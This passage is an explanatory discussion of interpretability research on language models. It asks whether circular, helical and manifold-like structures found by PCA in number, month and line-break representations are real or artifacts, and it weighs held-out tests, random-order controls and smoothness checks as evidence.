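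The reason, as in Karkada and colleagues' derivation, is that waves appear whenever similarity depends mainly on distance in a sequence. An arc or circle in a PCA plot therefore shows little more than that neighbours are similar, and a match between predicted and observed waves is weak evidence for a theory of what causes them. The comparison between seasonal words and number words supports the symmetry account better, because smoothness alone does not explain why seasonal words restore the order of the months and number words don't.

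The helix's period of 2 suggests that it is not just an artifact of PCA, which produces slow artificial waves first. A wave with a period of 2 puts each number opposite the next, which smoothness would not produce. The period of 100 is more doubtful, since PCA tends to create a single slow wave over the numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark were cautious about slow waves and chose this one partly because people count in tens. They also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and inserting its predictions did not restore the right answers, so the formula is not so flexible that it would work with any data.

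The line-break study's picture of a twisting curve depends on PCA, but its explanation of attention doesn't. The researchers computed the match between count and width from probes and the attention head's own matrices, and a random head did not show this match. Replacing the count with another value also changed the prediction as expected, which a plot alone could not guarantee.

Another doubt is whether these structures are smooth, as the word "manifold" implies. Robinson and others reported in 2025 that token embeddings fail tests for a smooth manifold. One way to test for smoothness is to count each point's neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a smooth surface, the number within a small distance of any point grows with the square of that distance. An abrupt change in this growth suggests a corner, a gap or a place where surfaces of different dimension meet.

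Failing such a test rules out a single smooth surface for a whole vocabulary of names, word fragments and punctuation, but one concept could still lie on a smooth curve, particularly in later layers, where the model has already used the context. Finding a smooth loop through the twelve months is weak evidence of this, because one can be drawn through any twelve points. Better evidence comes from values that weren't used to fit the curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark left out some numbers when they fitted the helix, and these numbers fell where expected between their neighbours. Sarfati and colleagues built a probe for an average of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, and it closely matched one trained directly.
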